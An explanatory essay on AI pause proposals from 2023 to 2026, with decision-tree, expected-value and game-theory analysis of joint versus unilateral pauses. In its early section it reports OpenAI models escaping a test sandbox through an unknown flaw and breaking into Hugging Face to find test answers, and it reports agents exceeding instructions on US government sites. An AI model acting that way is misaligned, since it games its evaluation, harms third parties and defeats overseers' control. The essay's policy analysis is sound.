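# Can a multilateral AI pause be a real policy when any one actor can only pause alone or not pause?

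## What an AI pause is and who has asked for one

An AI pause is a halt to developing AI systems beyond an agreed level of capability or computing power. It lasts for a set time or until some condition is met, and existing systems stay in use. It would apply only to frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that build the most capable AI systems. These include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Since March 2023, scientists, public figures and, most recently, the developers' own employees have signed public appeals about stopping or slowing this work. The proposed actions differ considerably between appeals.

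### Training, loss of control and the race

Developers train a new model by running an enormous quantity of text, images and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which software repeatedly changes to improve the network's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a process with several stages. The first training run gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes it for particular uses such as programming. Developers have also found that a finished model does better on hard problems when it uses more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. Few organisations can build a leading system from scratch, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars in chips, data and specialised labour.

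Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, researchers understand the inner workings of models poorly, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform once people use it. This leads to fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. The fear is strongest about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, explained in Asia Times that an AI system would not have to be malicious to cause this worry. A very capable system with the goal of ending climate change might conclude that it should remove humans because they emit greenhouse gases, and it would still be following its instructions exactly.

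*International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. An incident in July 2026 made that judgement less reassuring. OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol, together with a stronger unreleased one, on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software through real flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their closed test environment and reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after inferring that it might hold the answers to the test. The episode falls short of the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has a clear path back to control,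 because OpenAI was able to pause training afterwards. Still, the models had gone beyond their developer's limits to score well on a test.

"Race" is shorthand for a situation in which each developer sets its speed by what it expects its rivals to do. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, gives a loose list of what the companies compete for: artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task), recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), talent, the best models, or merely the top scores on tests. A great deal of money rides on the result. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%, and reports a belief among the companies that any one of them that slows alone risks defeat. (A prisoner's dilemma is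 a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.)

The United States and China are racing in the same sense. American companies and officials fear that China will take the lead if they slow down alone. Chinese developers already release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the country would not be "putting on brakes" while it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

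### Pausing and pacing, alone or together

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposed a pause in 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limits the pause to training models larger than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's strongest. Other AI research would continue, and so would the sale and use of existing products. The institute suggested measuring a model's size by the total computation used to train it. That measure is now somewhat outdated, because much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A limit on the first training run alone would now allow a good deal of progress.

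Pacing means slowing frontier development without halting it, for instance through waiting periods or mandatory outside tests. One example is the White House plan of August 2026 to vet frontier models before their wide release. Under such a plan, developers can keep training as fast as they like, but vetting delays the public release of each new model.

A unilateral pause is one that a single company or country makes regardless of what others do. OpenAI made one in late September 2026, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon reports that the company stopped training its latest models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the first, when the company paused frontier training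 and moved resources to safety after the break-in at Hugging Face.

In a multilateral pause, all the leading developers or states stop at once, each on condition that the others do too. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their Chinese counterparts could agree to train nothing above a certain size, with each free to start again if another broke the agreement. No such pause has happened in AI. Siegler compared the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula One, when every driver must slow down behind a safety car and none may overtake, but noted that there was no formal agreement to pause or slow AI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their own models had done in security tests, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Such pauses are unilateral even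 when they happen around the same time, because each company stops for its own investigation and not on condition that the other stops.

### The requests, 2023 to 2026

The first appeal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

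So the letter addressed the laboratories first and governments second. It is unclear whether the request was conditional. "Immediately" suggests that each laboratory should pause whatever its rivals do, while "all key actors" suggests a pause that begins only once everyone has joined. The letter gives no advice for a laboratory whose competitors refuse. The institute's explanation fits the second reading better. Its staff believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In response to the objection that other countries would catch up, they said six months was too short for that.

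No laboratory paused, and six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". It credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI in public. The letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, had by then begun to talk of "slowing down" AI development. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its writers' standing with the developers they needed to persuade.

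The letter also hid disagreement among its supporters. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Pause For Thought* reviews a 2023 debate among people who already thought AI dangerous, many of whom had signed. The organisers could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might jump when training resumed, and the most safety-minded companies would be the most likely to comply and lose ground. Some participants instead wanted governments to halt frontier training until a regulator was ready, and others wanted a total stop, which no company could bring about. A "surgical" pause would not need anyone else's consent. The leading developer would wait until it was close to building something dangerous, then use its lead to do safety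 work. If its rivals were two years behind, it could stop for almost two years and still come first. Proponents admit that a developer may not know how close the danger is or how long its lead is.

On 22 October 2025 the same institute released its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, now online as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its list of first signatories includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former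 Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement now has more than 134,000 signatures, according to the institute's website.

Signatories have described the request differently. Williams called it a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. A halt at a certain level of capability until two conditions hold is a pause by the ordinary definition, though possibly a very long one. The statement addresses nobody by name, but governments would presumably have to impose a prohibition, and it would bind every developer under them alike. The two conditions concern science and public opinion, not what other countries do, and the statement gives no guidance to a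 government whose rivals decline to impose a prohibition.

The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% of respondents said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure does not support that conclusion, because a person may dislike the lack of rules and still want their own country to get there first.

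By the summer of 2026, calls for a way to pause or slow AI development were coming from inside the companies. Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing in June, and in late July employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have signed. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They address only the US government, asking it to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" for deliberately pacing automated AI development at the frontier.

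The letter asks for the ability to slow down, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the wording was deliberate, because it let people sign who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed now, or ever. Signatories' comments support his reading. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Amodei still holds that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", in a November 2026 essay quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned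 of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, although only a small minority of staff signed it: by one count on 28 July, about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The signatories state that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But the letter does not commit any signatory or employer to slow down, even if every rival did. It is therefore not a conditional commitment, which is a promise to pause that takes effect only if named others pause too.

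Hardly anyone in this history asks one company or country to stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented on the 2026 letter that such measures work only if "done internationally". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that everyone must coordinate. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is an exception. He would pause first, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and negotiate afterwards.

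But none of these actors can bring about a joint pause alone. OpenAI's managers could stop OpenAI's training in September 2026, and Congress could pass a law that stopped every American company, but neither could stop a laboratory in Hangzhou. Someone who favours only a joint pause therefore wants something that depends on at least one other party's decision, and has not yet said what to do if that party refuses.

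## The choices an actor has: not pausing, pausing alone, or asking for a joint pause

A joint pause takes decisions by at least two actors, one after the other. The proposer asks for it and the responder answers. What the proposer does after a refusal is its fallback. Either party can be a company or a government. In the simplest case the United States asks China, and events can run in these ways:

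| Proposer's move | Responder's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | No pause |
| Pause alone | Follow, or keep going | A unilateral pause, unless the responder chooses to follow |
| Ask for a joint pause | Accept and comply | A multilateral pause |
| Ask for a joint pause | Accept and cheat | The proposer pauses alone without knowing it |
| Ask for a joint pause | Make a counter-offer | The proposer takes it, bargains on, or treats it as a refusal |
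| Ask for a joint pause | Refuse | The proposer turns to its fallback: it carries on, or pauses alone |

A multilateral pause appears only in the last column. It is a result, and the proposer can choose only from the first column.

The worst response for the proposer is for its rival to accept and then cheat. The proposer believes it is in a joint pause, so it has little reason to prepare for the rival's new systems, and it learns otherwise only when inspectors or spies find the hidden training run. The rival may also make a counter-offer. China, for example, might agree to six months where the United States wanted two years, or ask for American chips in return. A government can also leave a request unanswered indefinitely, so the proposer needs a date after which it will treat silence as a refusal. It must also decide whether to keep training during the talks. Lifland's plan of pausing first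 and negotiating afterwards combines two rows of the table, since the United States would pause alone and then ask for a joint pause.

### The argument that "multilateral pause" is an empty phrase

A sceptic can turn the tree into an argument:

1. An actor can choose only its own acts.
2. After a refusal, only two acts remain: carrying on and pausing alone.
3. The other side will almost certainly refuse.
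4. So anyone who favours a "multilateral pause" really favours either carrying on or pausing alone, and ought to say which.

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development (Philstar, 2026). It said that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this "an incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric". In posts collected in *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026), he predicts that the company will never take the option and will instead point to China and rush ahead, which would make its call for a joint pause the same in practice as not pausing.

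In any agreement, each actor chooses only its own acts. A homeowner can only put a house on the market and accept a bid, but selling it is still a real option. Similarly, an actor can offer to pause jointly, and a country can pass a law that takes effect on the day another country passes a matching one.

Whether an actor has only two choices after a refusal depends on what "carrying on" covers. If it covers everything short of a halt, the premise is true by definition, but carrying on then includes racing at full speed, pacing, signing a smaller agreement with whoever is willing, and asking again next year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has recommended a mixture of this kind. It wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, and the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and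 to prepare verification measures. A government that took this advice would be carrying on, but it would also be in a better position to ask for a pause later, after some accident had changed minds in both capitals. The premise therefore holds on any given day, but over several years a government can ask for a joint pause more than once.

The premise that the other side will almost certainly refuse is an empirical claim. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) supports it by quoting the group's earlier research. According to that research, an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. On this view, the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough for that, and would not want foreign inspectors looking at their most advanced hardware and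 software.

The head-count is too high for the kind of pause discussed here, which needs the consent only of the few organisations that can afford frontier training, not of the whole computer industry. Getting even a few parties to agree is still a problem. If five parties must all agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all five do is about 3%. In practice the decisions would not be independent. India, for example, would face a different question once the United States and China had both signed. The reluctance to accept inspectors is harder to answer. It lowers the odds of getting a joint pause and also the value of one, because a pause that nobody can inspect is worth much less.

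Past replies are a poor guide to the odds that a request for a joint pause will be accepted, because the answer depends partly on the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing down that also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. Beijing called it a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China could respond differently to an offer of equal restraint without chip controls, though acceptance would probably still be unlikely. The sceptic is right that the chance is low, but nobody has a good estimate of how low.

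Even if all three of the sceptic's premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player will do at every point where it might have to move, so "ask, and carry on if refused" and "carry on" are different strategies. They have the same outcome if the responder refuses, but different outcomes if it accepts. The likelihood of refusal does not make them identical, just as the low risk of a house fire does not make having insurance the same as not having it.

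The sceptic is right that someone who says only "I support a multilateral pause" has not said whether they would carry on or pause alone if others refused. These are very different policies, and if refusal is as likely as the sceptic thinks, they would lead to different actions in nearly every case. A call for a joint pause is therefore incomplete without a fallback. In its June statement, Anthropic correctly warned that without a global mechanism, companies and governments would have to make "difficult decisions about safety" under competitive pressure, but it did not say what it would decide.

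### What opponents hear, and what PauseAI asks for

When a proposal for a joint pause doesn't say what happens if the other side refuses, listeners supply their own answer. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, satirised this in a March 2026 dialogue called *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter says that America should start talks with China on a mutual pause that both sides can enforce. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The supporter asks whether the real objection is that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, that the benefits of AI would be lost, or that the economy would suffer if existing chatbots disappeared. The supporter has an answer to each, including mutual monitoring of data centres and a pause that stops only the training of new systems. Each time, the opponent repeats that China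 will race ahead while America pauses alone.

The supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Krueger and the campaign group PauseAI. Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing. Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China to do the same, and then the rest of the world. He points out that none of these steps has the United States pausing unilaterally.

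Alexander's opponent is a caricature, but real critics also mix up pausing alone and pausing jointly. To argue against a global moratorium, the Internet Governance Project quotes researchers who doubt that the great powers would trust each other enough "to stop unilaterally", although a global moratorium would not require any of them to do so. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against a plan whose last step was coordination with China. Leavy had more reason to object than Alexander's opponent, because an earlier step was for companies in democratic countries to limit their own rate of progress together, which would look from Beijing like one side slowing down.

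The opponent can also be read more charitably. Someone who is sure that China will refuse may suspect that a government worried enough to ask for a joint pause would pause alone after a refusal. Alexander's supporter answers this, but only in passing. The supporter doesn't think a unilateral pause would work, and if China declined, would want a preliminary framework that the two governments could use later, after a "warning shot". The fallback is therefore to continue AI development while preparing to ask again. The opponent would have had a harder time objecting if the supporter had said this first.

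Alexander quotes PauseAI accurately. PauseAI writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China must sign too. But it has also asked individual countries to pause on their own. In the 9 October 2024 version of its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) wrote that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States, or even just California, because nearly all the leading companies are there. PauseAI (2025) kept the sentence in a February 2025 revision. In both versions, PauseAI goes on to explain that the pause has to be global because nobody can expect a country or company to hold back for long while others do not.

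Together, these passages ask a country to pause alone immediately, for a while, in the hope that a treaty will take over. That is a coherent policy. The group's newer texts put less emphasis on pausing alone. PauseAI Global (2026) defines the movement's aim as a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI does not expect any single company or country to pause, given the money and power at stake, and concludes that the pause must be international. This forecast is compatible with thinking that somebody should pause alone. So Alexander is right about the group's main demand, but an opponent could have taken the idea of a unilateral pause from the 2024 proposal.

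### When asking is worth the cost

Whether to ask at all is a question about expected value. Let M be the value to the proposer of a joint pause, F the value of its best fallback, p the chance that the responder accepts, and k the cost of asking. A proposer who does not ask gets F. A proposer who asks gets M with probability p and F the rest of the time, and pays k either way:

value of asking = pM + (1 − p)F − k

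Subtracting F from this shows that asking pays when

p(M − F) > k

or, put another way, when p is greater than k ÷ (M − F). That ratio is the break-even chance of acceptance. The formula assumes that the proposer prefers a joint pause to its fallback. If it does not, M − F is negative and no chance of acceptance would justify paying to ask.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers on an arbitrary scale, that a joint pause is worth 60 to the proposer, carrying on is worth 40 and pausing alone is worth 30, and that asking reduces the proposer's payoff by 0.5. Carrying on is the better fallback, so F is 40 and acceptance would gain the proposer 20. Asking breaks even when the chance of acceptance is 0.5 ÷ 20, or 2.5%. A proposer who sees a 5% chance of acceptance does slightly better by asking (40.5 on average) than by carrying on without asking (40).

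If the proposer discovers that its lead over its rivals is longer than it had thought, it would lose less by pausing, and the value of pausing alone rises to 45. Pausing alone then replaces carrying on as its best fallback, so acceptance would add only 15 and the break-even chance rises to 3.3%. A 3% chance of acceptance, which was enough to justify asking before, is no longer enough. An actor should give up less to seek an agreement when it can do better without one.

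| Joint pause | Carrying on | Pausing alone | Cost of asking | Best fallback | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | Carry on | 2.5% |
| 60 | 40 | 45 | 0.5 | Pause alone | 3.3% |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 0.5 | Carry on | 5% |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 5 | Carry on | 25% |

The arithmetic shows that asking for a joint pause can be worthwhile even when the chance of acceptance is small, which answers the sceptic's objection. But it also supports the sceptic's complaint that calls for a joint pause tend to omit a fallback. In the first row, with a 5% chance of acceptance, asking improves the proposer's expected result by 0.5, while pausing alone after a refusal when carrying on was better would lower it by 9.5. When acceptance is unlikely, the choice of fallback therefore matters much more than the decision to ask.

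M has to cover everything that can happen after the responder accepts, including cheating. Suppose that a pause both sides keep is worth 70, that keeping to a pause while the other side cheats is worth 20, and that the chance of cheating is one in five. M is then the average, 60, which is the figure used above. If the chance of cheating is two in five, M falls to 50 and the break-even chance doubles to 5%. At three in five, M is 40, no better than carrying on, so the proposer has no reason to ask. Better verification can therefore make a request worthwhile by reducing cheating, even if it doesn't change the odds of acceptance.

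An honest pause also has downsides, and M must be net of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists the downsides of its own proposal, which concern America's technological lead, the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets. Its argument is that racing to superintelligence is riskier still. Someone who thinks that danger is remote would accept the same downsides but arrive at a much lower M.

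The cost of asking, k, can include delay. A proposer who keeps training during the talks loses little by waiting, but one who already thinks the danger calls for a pause, and delays pausing to protect its bargaining position, may lose a lot. Concessions made just to get the other side to the table, such as loosening chip controls, also count towards k, but those due only on acceptance belong in M. Asking may also make the proposer look weak to voters at home or to the rival, who may conclude that the proposer is afraid or falling behind.

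Sometimes k is negative. If a call for a joint pause wins a company goodwill among customers, recruits or investors, the company benefits from asking even when p is zero. Marcus thought Anthropic's June proposal was "perfectly timed for the IPO", the company's sale of shares to the public, which followed in November. Such a request may still be sincere and worth making, but it is no evidence that the company wants others to agree, because a company that hoped for a refusal would make the same request.

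### How the fallback changes the odds

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends partly on what the responder expects to happen after a refusal. If the responder expects the proposer to carry on, refusing means continuing an expensive and dangerous race. But if it expects the proposer to pause regardless, it may see little reason to agree, because refusing would give it a chance to catch up.

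Alexander's supporter argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America does, because China is losing the race. The argument works only if America would keep winning if China refused a joint pause. If China expected America to stop anyway, it would have a reason to wait.

In the illustrative numbers, one proposer values pausing alone at 45 and carrying on at 40. If the responder guesses this and expects to benefit from the proposer's pause without pausing itself, it might have only a 2% chance of accepting. Asking breaks even at 3.3%, so the proposer would do best to pause without asking. Announcing that it will carry on if refused would be better only if this raised the chance of acceptance above 27.5%, because the proposer would then get 40 instead of 45 after a refusal. The responder would also have reason to doubt the announcement, since the proposer would still prefer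 to pause if refused.

Pausing first might instead make a responder more willing to agree, if the responder worries more about the technology than about its rival. Lifland wants America to pause first partly for this reason. Which effect is stronger depends on what the responder fears most and on how far ahead the proposer is, since rivals have less to gain when an actor with a long lead pauses.

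### Amodei's post of 6 December 2026

Amodei wrote in a post on X on 6 December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the US AI industry should pause unilaterally, but "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length.

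He instead expects a "global slowdown" with four causes. Democracies would use strong regulation to pace their own developers. Export controls on chips, better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would slow China enough to let the democracies do this. China would also hold itself back a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control. The two sides would negotiate limited restraints, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses.

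Amodei rejects pausing alone, would accept a joint pause, and if refused would continue at a slower pace. This is a complete strategy, and it answers much of the complaint Marcus made in June. It is also consistent to call the chance of acceptance "very low" and still say "we should try" if the gain is large enough. If that chance were 1%, asking would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a joint pause over the slowdown were more than 100 times the downside of asking. Amodei gave no numbers for the chance, the gain or the downside.

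The press reports leave it unclear how much a joint pause would improve on the slowdown. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Amodei's belief that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) instead attributes the one or two extra years to the slowdown measures, in an optimistic scenario, with a smaller chance of more. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), fits the second account better, since he hoped there that slowing down might give "an extra year or two". If the fallback already gives that much time, the gap between M and F is narrower and the case for putting much into the request is weaker.

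His fallback of chip controls and tighter security would make refusing worse for China, which ought to make it more likely to agree. But chip controls were part of the package that China attacked in September.

The post is a change from the month before, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. A verified pause that bound China would remove the first objection. It would still delay the benefits, so by December he had either decided the delay was worth accepting or had never meant his objections to cover a pause that included China. He also wrote in the same passage that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That would be a unilateral pause, which the December post rules out without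 mentioning this exception.

Amodei is also not in a position to request a joint pause. A company can change its own conduct, and Anthropic had just announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. But an offer to China would have to come from the US government, so Anthropic needs a response from Washington first. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). When asked about the post on 8 December, China's foreign ministry called for a global governance framework. It neither accepted nor refused a pause, since no government had offered one.

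## When both sides would gain from a joint pause

Whether a responder would keep to a joint pause depends on what it would do if it were certain that the proposer would pause. If it would race ahead, its acceptance is worth little, but if it would prefer to pause too, the two sides only have to convince each other that they will pause. Game theorists call the first situation a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust game, and writers on AI disagree about which one the AI race resembles.

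### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the payoffs below to describe the view, which they reject, that each great power should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers show only how each power ranks the outcomes.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
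| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. If they play only once, a request for a joint pause makes no difference, because even if B agrees, both know that each would gain by racing. A deal would help only if something else, such as inspections backed by penalties, made cheating unprofitable.

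In a trust game the best reply is to copy the other side:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, who think a race to superintelligence has this form. They argue that racing invites a pre-emptive attack by a frightened rival and makes loss of control more likely, and that even a winner who kept control could see its own democracy fall to the few people running the system. (Read in the usual order, with the row player first, their own table gives the lone pauser 2 and the lone racer 0. That would make pausing best whatever the rival did, so the table here swaps the two to match their text.)

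The trust game has two Nash equilibria, the joint pause and the joint race. In each, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks that B will pause with probability q. Pausing is then worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better if q is above one in nine, or about 11%. A request to pause can therefore matter if the other side believes it. If a request raised each side's confidence that the other would pause from 5% to 20%, both would switch from racing to pausing, although neither side's interests had changed.

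Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". But the 11% figure is low because they set the payoff for a joint pause at 10, and less favorable payoffs can require much more confidence.

A request also fails if one side prefers a joint race to a joint pause, a game known as deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that can create this preference. Over a whole game, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each, and two who always choose the unsafe one expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a final disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Similarly, a government that thought advanced AI was nearly safe would see a joint pause as a loss, and reassurance about its rival would not change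 its mind.

### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives the game from assumptions about the race itself. The paper is not neutral, since its co-authors include Dung and two people from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. But it gives all its formulas, so anyone can recompute the results.

Two states each choose once, at the same time, to race or to pause. Five quantities determine what they get:

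| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability | 0 means parity |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win | 0 to 1 |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | May exceed 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty: how far luck can outweigh capability | 0.1 or 0.2 in the paper's examples |
| s | Safety level | 1 when pausing, 0.85 when racing |

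A winner with safety level s avoids catastrophe with probability s. A state that races and wins has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so a catastrophe is worse than a safe loss by C. If C is also 1, the gap between a catastrophe and a safe loss is the same as the gap between a safe loss and a safe win.

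If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

which is 50% at parity and 73% when Δ and σ are both 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed by skimping on safety. Roussel and colleagues express this with a boost, B = (1 − s) ÷ σ. If P is a state's chance of winning when both choose alike, its other chances are

racing against a pauser: P ÷ (P + (1 − P)e^(−B))

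pausing against a racer: P ÷ (P + (1 − P)e^B)

If two states are level and σ = 0.2, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68%. If σ = 0.1, so that luck matters less, its chance rises from 50% to 82%.

A state's expected payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [own s − (1 − own s)C] + (chance of losing) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)C]

With two equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives these payoffs to one of them:

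| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.219 | Trust game |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | −0.025 | 0.015 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

So the two states can be in any of three games, depending on how bad they think a loss of control would be. Each state has two thresholds for C. Above its cooperation threshold it pauses if its rival pauses, and above its unilateral threshold it pauses even if its rival races. Writing L for a state's chance of losing when both choose alike, the thresholds are

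cooperation: W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

unilateral: sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

With two states there are four thresholds, which Roussel and colleagues use to divide the possibilities into four worlds. In Preemption, a joint race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a joint race and a joint pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

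### Where a request does its work

For equal states, the formulas give the following thresholds:

| σ | W | Pauses if the rival pauses: C above | Pauses even if the rival races: C above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A request for a joint pause is useful between the two thresholds. Above the higher one, the request is unnecessary because each state would pause anyway. Below the lower one, each state would race even if its rival paused, so a state that receives the request has reason to refuse, or to accept and then cheat.

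In this model, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race at every value of C, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because pausing removes the danger and leaves their chances of winning the same. A responder with C = 0.5 would therefore accept a pause that neither side could break if the alternative was a joint race, but it wouldn't keep a promise to pause that nobody could check.

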